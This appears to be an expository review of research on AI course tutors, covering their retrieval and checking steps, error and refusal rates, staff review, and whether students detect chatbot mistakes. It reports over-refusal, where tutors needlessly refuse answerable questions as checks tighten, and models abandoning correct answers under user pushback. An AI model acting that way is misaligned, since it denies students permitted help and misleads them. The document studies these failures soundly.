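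A tutor can also improve by different amounts on correctness and on grounding, which is how well the course material supports its claims. Hossain and colleagues compared their *EduGuard* tutor with another tutor that retrieved course passages and checked its own work, and EduGuard's advantage was smaller on correctness than on grounding. A department that reports only how often its tutor's answers match the course notes may therefore overestimate the gain in correctness.

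A course-grounded tutor is the better source on what an assignment requires or how a lecturer uses a term. On standard material, such as the difference between two kinds of damages, a strong general-purpose model may do as well or better. A student can also give a general-purpose chatbot some course context by pasting in the assignment. Van Mullem and colleagues did something similar when they gave the models the assignment, the student's code and the failing tests, and the better models outscored the teaching staff. They did not test the same models without that context, so it is unknown how much it helped.

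A university that wants to run a tutor on its own computers will usually have to accept a weaker model. In the maths test, Qwen3.5-35B with the textbook scored well below GPT-4o-mini without it (0.384 against 0.475). The textbook closed only a little more than half of the gap between the two models, so students who moved from the stronger chatbot to the local tutor might well get worse answers on general mathematics, even though those answers would include page references.

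## How do course tutors limit errors, and where does this fail?

A tutor with access to the course documents can still search them badly, misread what it finds, or answer a question they do not cover. Designers therefore add steps around the language model to improve the search, check the draft answer, or withhold it. Steps that block bad answers also block some good ones, so a tutor's error rate is hard to interpret without the share of questions it refused.

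### One question through Jill Watson

Jill Watson, the Georgia Tech tutor that Taneja and colleagues built on GPT-3.5, follows most of the steps that later tutors use. Suppose a student has been asking about Mini-Project 2 and then types "When is it due?"

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the course's PDF files into overlapping passages of at least 500 characters, or about 90 to 100 words, and stores the document name and page number with each. GPT-3.5 then tidies and summarizes each passage. The summaries help when, for example, a document names an exam on one line and gives its date on another. A separate model converts the tidied text and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

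The student's question goes through five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the question so that it makes sense alone, as "When is Mini-Project 2 due?" The original wording would give the search almost nothing to match.
2. GPT-3.5 classifies the question as one about the course, one about Jill Watson itself, a greeting, or irrelevant. Irrelevant questions get a fixed reply that asks the student to rephrase.
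3. The software turns the question into an embedding, ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to it, and keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-3.5 receives the five best passages, the current date and the conversation so far. Its instructions are to answer only from those passages, cite the document and page, and say so if the passages contain no answer. In that case the software supplies the next five, and so on through all four batches.
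5. GPT-3.5 receives the answer and its passages again and judges whether the passages imply the answer. If they do not, the student sees a warning that confidence is low and that the answer needs checking.

In the published example, the answer gives the deadline as 9 am on Monday 25 September 2023 and cites page 13 of the syllabus.

An error at one step carries over to the next. If each of the first four steps independently went right 95% of the time, all four would go right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The entailment check cannot catch all of these errors because it compares the answer with the passages, not with what the student meant. If the first step interpreted "it" as Mini-Project 1, the answer would give the wrong project's deadline, and the passages would fully support that answer.

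*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes CourseChat, a tutor that runs on the University of Lethbridge's own computers. A student who has just read about net present value might ask it, "Can you show me that with numbers?" In scripted dialogues for six courses, the older software kept its search on the intended topic in 23% to 52% of such follow-ups, depending on the course. An improved version with the same language model did so in 90% to 100%. These figures measure only whether the search was on topic, so the answers could still be wrong.

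Nobody has measured how much Jill Watson's entailment check helps. The first version that students used, in fall 2023, had neither the check nor the page citations. In one conversation from that course, Jill Watson expanded RPM, the name of a project, as "Resource Planning and Management". It stands for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of visual puzzle, and Jill Watson gave the right name only after the student objected. Entailment checks are meant to catch details like this, which a model adds without support from the course documents.

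### Checking an answer claim by claim

Jill Watson's check gives one verdict on the whole answer. EduGuard, the programming tutor that Hossain and colleagues built, tests each claim separately, and a claim passes at a probability of 0.65 or above. It then calculates

U = unsupported claims / all claims

If U is above 0.20, the language model rewrites the answer using the results of the check. If the second draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with some guidance. For example, when a student asked which question would be on a quiz, EduGuard offered practice objectives instead of a guess.

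Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and the checker gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.31. Eight claims pass and two fail, so U is 2/10 = 0.20. That does not exceed the threshold, so the student receives the answer with both unsupported claims. If the claim at 0.70 had scored 0.60, U would be 0.30 and the model would have to try again.

The rule is stricter with short answers. One unsupported claim in four gives a U (the share of claims that are unsupported) of 0.25 and triggers a rewrite, while one in five gives 0.20 and does not. U also depends on how the software divides sentences into claims. If it splits a well-supported sentence in two, U falls even though the answer is the same.

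Hossain and colleagues tested EduGuard on 600 questions about introductory programming. They also tested simpler versions to measure how much each part contributes. All the versions in the table write their answers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Version | Correct answers | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, told to tutor by asking questions | 82.5% | 16.8% |
| Model with retrieval only | 84.8% | 10.8% |
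| EduGuard without the checker | 86.8% | 10.0% |
| EduGuard with the same model as writer and checker | 87.4% | 7.7% |
| Full EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% |

Removing the checker doubled the share of unsupported claims and led to about 20 more incorrect answers among the 600. A separate checking model worked better than having Llama check its own writing, probably because a model that writes a false statement will often miss the error when checking. Jill Watson uses the weaker arrangement, with GPT-3.5 both writing and checking the answers.

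EduGuard's reported 4.9% share of unsupported claims may be too low. Hossain and colleagues also report that the retrieved passages support 89.4% of its claims. By their formulas, the two shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94.3%. The researchers may have counted an unsupported claim only when the tutor presented it as fact. Counting every claim the passages did not support gives about one in ten.

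The test may also overstate EduGuard's performance, because two instructors and three graduate assistants wrote its questions for the study. A second test used 150 questions that people posted publicly about CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course. EduGuard answered 86.7% of these correctly, and 6.8% of its claims were unsupported. GPT-4o-mini, given tutoring instructions but no course documents, answered 81.0% correctly. With only 150 questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap (81–91% for EduGuard and 75–86% for GPT-4o-mini). The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024, so the result does not show whether EduGuard would beat the chatbots students use now.

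Ten undergraduates also tried both tutors, each solving one programming task with EduGuard and a similar one with GPT-4o-mini. Their scores rose from 68.4% to 81.2% with EduGuard and from 67.9% to 74.2% with GPT-4o-mini. As a share of the possible improvement, these gains are 0.41 and 0.20:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The students relied too heavily on the tutor in 17% of cases with EduGuard and 38% with GPT-4o-mini, which more often gave complete answers that they copied unchanged. Ten students are too few to show whether EduGuard teaches better, and the uncertainty ranges for the final scores overlap. The test came straight after the session, so it did not measure what the students remembered later.

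### Where the steps fail

Hossain and colleagues examined 110 of EduGuard's failures, which included wrong answers, over-cautious refusals and badly pitched hints. In the largest group, 31%, the retrieved passages lacked the detail needed for a particular error message or assignment. Another 18% came from mixed language. Some students wrote Bangla programming terms in Latin letters, and the search failed to match them with the English terms in the course materials.

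In a ten-question audit of CourseChat, the search missed the relevant passages four times even though they were in the collection. A larger language model would not fix that. The developers chose the questions to diagnose problems, so the audit can't give an overall error rate.

Sometimes the course materials don't contain the answer. When a student asked Jill Watson for the grading rubric for the first homework, it replied that its documents did not include one and suggested asking the instructor or checking the course website. This is the right response, but it leaves the question unanswered. Staff can add the rubric to the collection, but keeping the collection up to date takes time throughout the term.

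Jill Watson also fails on questions that span a whole chapter, such as Taneja and colleagues' example "Summarize chapter 15", because its model receives only five passages at a time, or roughly 500 words. Even all 20 passages total only about 2,000 words, some of them repeated because the passages overlap, so an 8,000-word chapter will not fit. Jill Watson can answer such questions only if the documents already contain a summary, which an instructor could write and upload.

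A checker can't settle some claims about code by reading alone, and these claims caused 24% of the EduGuard failures. For example, a tutor might tell a student that a Python loop over `range(1, 10)` runs ten times, when it runs nine times because Python leaves out the last number. A slide may state that rule, but the checker still has to apply it to this loop, and longer programs require many such steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest also running the code, which would settle a claim like this.

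A tutor can also find the right passage and explain it wrongly. In the CourseChat audit, two of the ten answers contradicted their sources and one had only partial support, yet every citation led to a real passage. The developers then tried using an entailment classifier to catch such errors. At the threshold they proposed, it caught simplified versions of some errors but missed two that CourseChat had made. It also classed an invented teaching example as neither supported nor contradicted, so a rule that blocked every unsupported sentence would have blocked a legitimate way of teaching.

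Requiring exact quotations did not prevent all errors either. The CourseChat team tested a larger model that had to list word-for-word quotations before its answer, and software checked that each one appeared in the source. Nine of 12 answers passed, but one of them was seriously wrong because it turned a qualified statement about the benefits of holding cash into a guarantee. The software withheld the other three, including one to a question that the sources could answer.

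### The cost in refused questions

A stricter checker lets through fewer unsupported claims but blocks more acceptable answers. Hossain and colleagues measured this by varying the maximum value of U that EduGuard allows. The third column gives the share of acceptable answers that the tutor refused or rewrote.

| Largest U accepted | Unsupported claims | Needlessly refused or rewritten | Correct answers |
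|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.15 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.20 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Tightening the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 removed about one unsupported claim in every hundred, but it nearly doubled the share of needless refusals and rewrites and lowered correctness by 2.2 points. A rewrite only delays the student's answer, but Hossain and colleagues do not separate rewrites from refusals, so it is unclear how many students would get no answer. The results at 0.20 match those of the main 600-question test. If the team picked the threshold after seeing this table, the main result is slightly too favourable.

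Refusals can be common even without a claim checker. In 400 scripted turns across five courses, CourseChat replied 93 times that it had found no matching passage. Twelve of these replies were correct, because the student had asked about a module outside the one the instructor had selected. Most of the other 81 (about 20% of all turns) covered 24 topics. When the developers searched for these topics in clean wording, they found material on 19 of them. The course usually had the answer, but the search missed it because of how the question was phrased.

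Tutors can also refuse too rarely, and giving the model more text can make this worse. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, Li and Iwata (2026) built a tool that uses a small, locally run model to answer questions from the syllabuses of 97 courses at a Japanese university. They also wrote 25 questions that the syllabuses could not answer. The model generally refused these less often as it was given more passages. With no syllabus text, it had refused 70 of 75 questions that the syllabuses could answer.

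Li and Iwata suggest that some of the extra passages looked relevant and led the model to give a plausible answer. The answers also became less faithful to the sources once the model had more than about ten passages. There were only 25 unanswerable questions, so each one changes the refusal rate by four percentage points, and the overall decline is more reliable than any single step in it.

Jill Watson limits this risk by showing the model only five passages at a time. But each new batch gives the model another chance to answer a question it should refuse. If it wrongly found an answer in 5% of batches, and these errors were independent, it would answer about 19% of unanswerable questions within four batches (1 − 0.95⁴). Trying more batches also recovers some answers missing from the first, so a designer has to measure both effects.

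### Automatic scores that can hide errors

A university that wants to know how often its tutor is wrong may be tempted to use automatic scores, since expert marking is slow. Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, scored their tutor this way on 660 test questions for three courses at Abertay University in Dundee. They used four measures from a standard toolkit called RAGAS, each running from 0 to 1:

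- Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support.
- Answer relevancy is how closely the answer fits the question.
- Context precision is how much of the retrieved text is relevant to a reference answer.
- Context recall is the share of the reference answer that the retrieved text supports.

The last two measures need a reference answer, normally written by an expert. Rumble and colleagues had none, so they used the tutor's own answer as the reference, and they say the two scores therefore measure only internal consistency. If a student asks when Assignment 2 is due, and the tutor retrieves and gives the deadline for Assignment 1, both scores would be high because the retrieved text matches the tutor's answer. An expert's reference would show the mistake.

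The other two scores might not reveal the mistake either. The answer is faithful because it follows its source, and relevant because it gives a date in reply to a question about a deadline. Li and Iwata warn that relevancy scores can reward a wrong answer that sounds right and penalise a correct "I do not know".

LEA's context precision was 0.88 to 0.90 in all three courses, but this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy because the tutor supplied its own reference. Faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support, needs no reference and varied more. It averaged 0.69 for the machine-learning course LEA was designed for, 0.61 for a data-structures course and 0.50 for a psychology course.

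Some of those unsupported claims may be true. A language model wrote the questions from each course's learning objectives, which the documents may not fully cover, so the tutor may have answered some questions correctly from its training. Rumble and colleagues also suspect that the tutor's instructions, which they had tuned on the machine-learning course, contributed to the unsupported claims. A department that adopts a tutor from another department should therefore test it again on its own course.

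### When staff approve the answers

Staff can also check answers before or after students see them. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes a tool that drafts forum replies for a programming course at the University of Auckland. The instructor can ask for a list of relevant course materials and old forum posts, choose which to use, and add instructions. GPT-4 then writes a draft, which students see only after the instructor has reviewed it. The instructor reported a lighter workload but found the tool weak on complex questions that depended on context.

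At EPFL, a small model trained on a calculus course's past questions replied to students almost immediately, and the instructor reviewed each reply within 24 hours. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* covers 569 questions from autumn 2025. The instructor endorsed 26.3% of the replies unchanged, added a comment to 27.6%, edited 1.4% and deleted 44.7%. He rarely edited because correcting a reply often took more effort than adding to it or writing a new one.

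The instructor usually deleted replies because they were too complex for the student or answered a different question from the one the student meant, rather than because of factual errors. Before the course began, five calculus instructors had marked 75.3% of the model's answers to 150 test questions as fully correct and another 12% as mostly correct. Based on that test alone, a department would have expected the instructor to delete far fewer than 45% of the replies. The team kept changing the system during the semester, so the later rates may differ from the average.

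When staff review replies only after publication, students can act on a bad reply for up to a day before it is checked. This gap matters most just before deadlines, when students at EPFL asked the most questions. Holding replies until staff approve them closes the gap but removes the immediate help that students valued.

Software could do part of the review, but it would miss some of the most important errors. The EPFL team also had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the 150 test answers. It marked six of them (4%) as fully correct when the instructors had marked them as incorrect. Software alone would therefore have approved nearly a third of the roughly 19 answers that the instructors judged incorrect.

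*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports the most detailed figures on tutors approving chatbot messages before they are sent. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools took part in a trial on Eedi's mathematics platform. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. A qualified teacher, one of 17 in the trial, read each LearnLM message and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

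The teachers sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They changed only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. Of all the changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

The trial found five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or 0.1%, but it probably missed some. After the trial, the teachers checked only the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any errors they overlooked in the 2,691 drafts they sent unchanged. The task was also easy to get right, because LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and most of its messages were short questions with few facts.

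Pupils did about as well with LearnLM supervised by teachers as with a human tutor. When pupils retried a question they had just got wrong, 93.0% got it right with LearnLM, 91.2% with a human tutor and 65.4% with a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on that question could be chance, since the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial cannot show how much the teachers' checking contributed.

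Teachers approved far more drafts in the UK trial than the instructor did at EPFL, but this does not show that LearnLM is the better tutor. The UK teachers reviewed one-line prompts about a known question, while the EPFL model explained calculus in reply to whatever students asked. When a pupil is waiting, a teacher may also approve a message that is only adequate.

The main drawback of approval is the staff time it takes, and neither study measured this well. The UK teachers said they could handle more pupils at once, but they switched between supervising and tutoring in the same lessons, so the team could not measure the time saved. At EPFL, the instructor needed about three and a half hours to rate 40 test answers from one model, or more than five minutes per answer. Approving a live reply probably takes less time than rating it on several scales, but the time would still add up across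 hundreds of questions.

Staff can also check AI-generated written feedback, where a short delay matters less. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, teaching assistants could adopt, correct or ignore an AI tool's suggested feedback on students' drafts. Students whose assistants had the tool wrote better final drafts (p = 0.015). The suggestions were sometimes too general when an answer was nearly right. For example, one student called two goods "substitutes" when the marking guide required "substitutes in consumption", and an assistant had to spot the difference.

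Staff can also approve material before the course starts. CourseChat has a bank of 435 practice questions with stored hints, answers and source excerpts, so students who practise with them don't rely on newly written answers. But instructors have not yet reviewed the bank, and its automatic checks confirm only that the questions work and still match their sources.

### Study modes in general-purpose chatbots

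In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added Study Mode, Guided Learning and Learning Mode to their chatbots. These modes ask the student questions and give hints instead of answering straight away. According to Rumble and colleagues, the modes change only the model's instructions and add no knowledge of the student's course beyond what the student pastes in. They should therefore do little to prevent errors about deadlines, project rules or a lecturer's own definitions.

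No independent study has yet measured how often these modes give wrong answers to coursework questions. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) reports that nobody had systematically evaluated OpenAI's and Google's modes in live classrooms. In July 2026, Rumble and colleagues still found little independent classroom evidence, although the companies had begun to publish their own evaluations.

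*TeachLM* (2025) reports the closest thing to a test, dozens of informal conversations between researchers and the three modes, which then ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers found that the modes often missed the student's context, gave away answers and wrote too much. They did not count errors, and they had a reason to judge the modes harshly because they were developing a teaching model of their own. According to the paper, better evidence is slow to appear because the companies offered the modes only in their apps and not through an API, so researchers had to type every test question by hand.

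A study mode that mostly asks questions states fewer facts, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong. But it must also judge the student's answers, which is a harder task for some models. In tests by Petukhova and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano made factual errors in most of its replies to students' maths mistakes, while GPT-5 rarely did. A study mode's reliability may therefore depend mostly on which model the student's plan provides.

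## Do students notice the errors, and does practice in checking help?

Checking software and staff review stop some errors before students see them. Students using an ordinary chatbot have neither, so the harm from an error depends partly on whether they notice it. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and also tested how well people could spot them.

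The 12 participants were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and a software engineer. All had at least three years of programming experience, and only one rated their own skill at beginner level. For each question, participants saw two answers in the same format and in random order, one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and one written by a person on Stack Overflow. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but not consult ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Each participant completed about five questions in the 20 minutes allowed.

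Participants failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. Students doing coursework would probably miss more, because the participants were experienced, knew their task was to judge correctness, and had a second answer to compare with ChatGPT's.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so someone who picked its answers with no regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. With so few choices, the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be due to chance. But if participants had been good at spotting errors, most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been right.

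Seven of the 12 participants in a study by Kabir and colleagues said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors in it. With so few participants, only a very strong link would have been significant. Participants missed errors most often when checking meant running code or reading long documentation.

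### Errors planted in a tutor's answers

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so some researchers plant the errors themselves. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error on the topic each learner was studying. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the study had 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time, or use an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the team paid a small bonus for doing so.

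On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. If that chance applied independently to each error, a learner who met five errors would report none of them 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

Some learners may have noticed an error and ignored it without pressing the button, so the true detection rate could be higher. The practice scores suggest that this was uncommon. Learners who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, while a comparison group that met none got 60–66% on the same problems. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the groups were not formed purely by chance. Other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but only a large difference would explain all of it.

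Detection was much rarer here than in the Purdue test, where participants recognised 61% of the wrong answers. This is partly because the Purdue participants had to judge every answer, whereas the statistics learners had to notice errors unprompted while concentrating on something else. Studying with a chatbot is much more like the statistics learners' task.

The team found that people who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Women and people who knew less statistics lost more marks on the practice problems when the chatbot misled them.

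### What students need to know to notice

Many of the statistics learners decided whether to check a reply based on whether it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has little knowledge to compare the reply with. A beginner with a mistaken idea may also accept a wrong reply because it agrees with the mistake.

In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), students used ChatGPT during a physics laboratory session on sound. One group knew enough about sound to notice that an equation from ChatGPT had the right form but a gas constant in the wrong units. Another group knew little or nothing about waves and could hardly challenge what ChatGPT told them. In most other exchanges, the groups seemed to accept the answers as true.

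Students' own accounts fit this pattern. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often described catching errors in coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. But students can describe only the errors they noticed, so it's unclear from their accounts how many they missed in other topics.

A survey in which students report no errors is poor evidence that a tutor makes none. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), most people who used an assistant for lecture videos said they had found no errors. Two experts then read the answers and judged 97.6% of them factually correct. The lecture material was mostly new to the users, and the researchers thought they had probably not recognised the few errors.

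Whether students notice an error depends on its type as well as on what they know. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 2023 research in which feedback that confirmed a student's mistake was especially hard to detect and harmed learning. Students have a reason to recheck an answer that is marked wrong, but not one that is marked right.

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is an unreliable check. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects, so a student can't tell whether a changed answer is a real correction or just agreement with the user.

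### Do errors lower later test results?

The statistics learners answered their practice problems while the chatbot was still misleading them, so a later test would be needed to show whether the errors did lasting damage. Hossain and colleagues, in their work on *EduGuard*, cite an experiment that included such a test and had a surprising result.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a trial published in 2025, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups, all of which worked on 12 mathematics problems. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was wrong every time, and one got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after.

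Learners who got entirely wrong feedback improved significantly more than those who got none, as did learners who got accurate feedback. Those who got the wrong feedback also took longer and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they realised something was wrong and so thought harder about the problems. Learners who had scored higher on the first test were better at recognising wrong feedback.

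Feedback that is always wrong is easy to distrust, and learners can often rework a maths problem to find the error. Feedback that is wrong half the time is closer to what an unreliable chatbot gives, and the group that received it showed no significant gain over the group without feedback. That doesn't prove that mixed feedback is worse, because each group had only about 63 learners. The test also came straight after practice and repeated the same questions, so the trial provides little evidence about what learners remembered a month later.

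In another experiment, an unreliable chatbot helped students substantially. For *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 165 undergraduates in an introductory physics course and got usable results from 141. The students took a 30-question test of ideas about force and motion. Half then spent up to 40 minutes discussing their wrong answers with GPT-4o, and the other half discussed the history of physics with it. The team had told students to treat GPT-4o as a fallible classmate that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. When the team asked GPT-4o the test questions directly, it got 59% right from written descriptions of the diagrams and 49% from the diagrams themselves.

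| Average test score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their own mistakes | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% |

These gains are 0.46 and 0.23 of the possible improvement. Weijers and colleagues also had experts mark the conversations for accuracy and found early evidence that students improved whether or not GPT-4o was correct. Explaining and arguing about one's reasoning can help even when the other party is mistaken. But the comparison group talked about something irrelevant, so the trial doesn't show how much better an accurate chatbot would have done, or whether reading a textbook for 40 minutes would have worked as well.

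### The Turkish mathematics trial

The strongest evidence on errors in real classrooms comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 17, to one of three arrangements in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised with or without AI and took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

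One set of classes practised with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A second used a GPT-4 tutor whose instructions included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and directions to give hints but withhold the answer. The third had only course books and notes.

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the book-only classes on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts 839 students in the trial and puts the plain chatbot's effect on the exam at −0.19 standard deviations. That loss is modest, but the practice sessions covered only about 15% of the term's mathematics.

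Bastani and colleagues gave the plain chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the message students sent most often, "What is the answer?" It answered correctly 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of replies, and in another 8% the steps were correct but the arithmetic was wrong.

These errors might seem to explain the lower exam scores. To find out, Bastani and colleagues estimated how the chatbot's error rate on each practice problem affected students' scores on that problem and on the matching exam problem. Their model has the form

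effect of the chatbot = a + b × (share of replies with wrong reasoning) + c × (share with wrong arithmetic)

Here a is the effect an error-free chatbot would have had. Putting the estimates and the average error rates into the formula splits the effect into parts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Part of the effect | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no errors (a) | +0.362 | −0.035 |
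| Wrong reasoning (42% of replies) | −0.188 | −0.012 |
| Wrong arithmetic (8% of replies) | −0.039 | −0.008 |
| Total | +0.135 | −0.055 |

The totals closely match the effects that the trial measured directly, +0.137 and −0.054.

On a problem where the chatbot's reasoning was always wrong, students who had the chatbot scored an estimated 0.09 lower than those with only books (0.362 − 0.448). They could have ignored the chatbot and done about as well as the other classes, so their lower scores suggest that many copied wrong answers without noticing. This fits the low detection rates in the statistics experiment.

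The chatbot's errors account for about 0.020 of the 0.055 loss on the exam, a little over a third. The other 0.035 would have occurred even if the chatbot had always been right. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions instead of working them out.

The evidence suggests a smaller role for errors but doesn't rule out a larger one. None of the three exam estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, and they are uncertain enough that the chatbot's wrong reasoning could have caused most of the exam loss or none of it. The tutor's better result doesn't settle the question either, because the tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld answers, and either difference could have protected students.

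GPT-4 in 2023 was also far less accurate at school mathematics than current chatbots. Newer models would mislead students less often during practice, but their accuracy makes them more tempting to copy from. If students scored lower on the exam because they had used GPT-4 as a crutch, much of that loss would remain even with a more accurate chatbot.

### Is students' trust well placed?

Trust is calibrated when students' confidence in an answer rises and falls with its chance of being right. Rejecting every chatbot answer would catch all the errors but also discard the correct answers.

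In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of conversations with an early version of ChatGPT, students followed its advice in about 52% of interactions and their own reasoning in the rest. Only 13 interactions, about 4%, counted as "inappropriate reliance". That is a share of all interactions, including those in which ChatGPT was right, so it doesn't measure how often students caught errors. Some students also made mistakes after getting correct advice. One asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and received a correct reply, but then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using Celsius where the formula needs kelvin.

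Several experiments suggest that students judge a chatbot by how helpful it feels. The physics students who had been warned about GPT-4o's errors rated 91% of their conversations with it as fairly or very helpful and fewer than 5% as unhelpful. These ratings may be accurate, since a conversation can help despite containing a mistake, but they don't measure how often GPT-4o was right.

The Turkish students misjudged their own learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who used the tutor believed they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although their exam scores were no higher.

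Course-grounded tutors pose a particular problem because the features that make them more reliable also make them look reliable. In the physics class on sound, one group said it might not fully trust ChatGPT's answers without sources or citations. That is sensible, but a citation is weak evidence if nobody reads the cited page. The CourseChat audit found that a real passage can contradict the answer that cites it. A student who sees a page number from the course textbook may well trust such an answer more than the same answer from ChatGPT.

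A tutor's behaviour might improve students' calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In a small pilot by Hossain and colleagues, ten students rated their confidence, and the calibration error was 0.13 with EduGuard and 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini. EduGuard more often had students follow a loop step by step, predict what code would output or work out why a test had failed, and each of those tasks shows students whether they have understood. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.07–0.21 and 0.16–0.33), so the difference may not hold up in a larger group.

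### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a written warning that the chatbot can be wrong. ChatGPT already shows one, but many people learn to ignore it. Researchers have recently tested whether a more prominent warning changes what students do.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some pupils saw a pop-up message warning that Maddox could make mistakes and asking them to think critically about his guidance. The others saw a shorter message that asked them only to read what Maddox wrote carefully. Each message appeared three times, once for each new method of solving the equations.

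Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who did not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The two groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same time. The planned final test produced no usable results because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking it.

The warning changed behaviour, but it's unclear whether the change was an improvement. Maddox ran on fixed rules and never made a mistake, so the experiment could not measure whether warned pupils catch more errors. They may have asked for more hints to compare one with another, or because the warning made them less sure of themselves. Pupils who doubt a tutor gain little by asking it again, since the second hint may repeat the first mistake.

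Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, followed up the statistics experiment by changing how the chatbot wrote. One version always expressed uncertainty about its answers, and another gave shorter answers. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the first version, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners stopped using the chatbot, and the researchers concluded that a tutor also has to keep them engaged with the material.

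If a chatbot hedges every answer, the hedges don't help learners tell good answers from bad ones. Learners trust all its answers less, so they avoid some mistakes but also reject some correct help. Kabir and colleagues argue that each answer should instead come with its own indication of how uncertain it is and how much of it may be wrong. That would help only if the indications were accurate, and accurate estimates are hard to get from the models themselves because they tend to guess confidently.

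The shorter answers improved detection only for errors involving a logical fallacy. Learners probably found a bad step in an argument easier to see with less text around it. A short false statement of fact looks no more suspicious than a long one, and learners have to consult another source to catch it. Learners with the shorter answers did not use other sources more than before.

### Exercises in checking

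Some instructors make checking part of the assignment. The Michigan chemistry students had to verify their chatbots' references and found faults in 47% of them. The students often became more critical of chatbots' output.

That is a change in attitude, and it could fade once nobody requires students to check. Students found many faults because they were told to look up every reference, so the count doesn't show how many they would catch on their own. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same students a later essay with no instruction to check, and count the false references they handed in.

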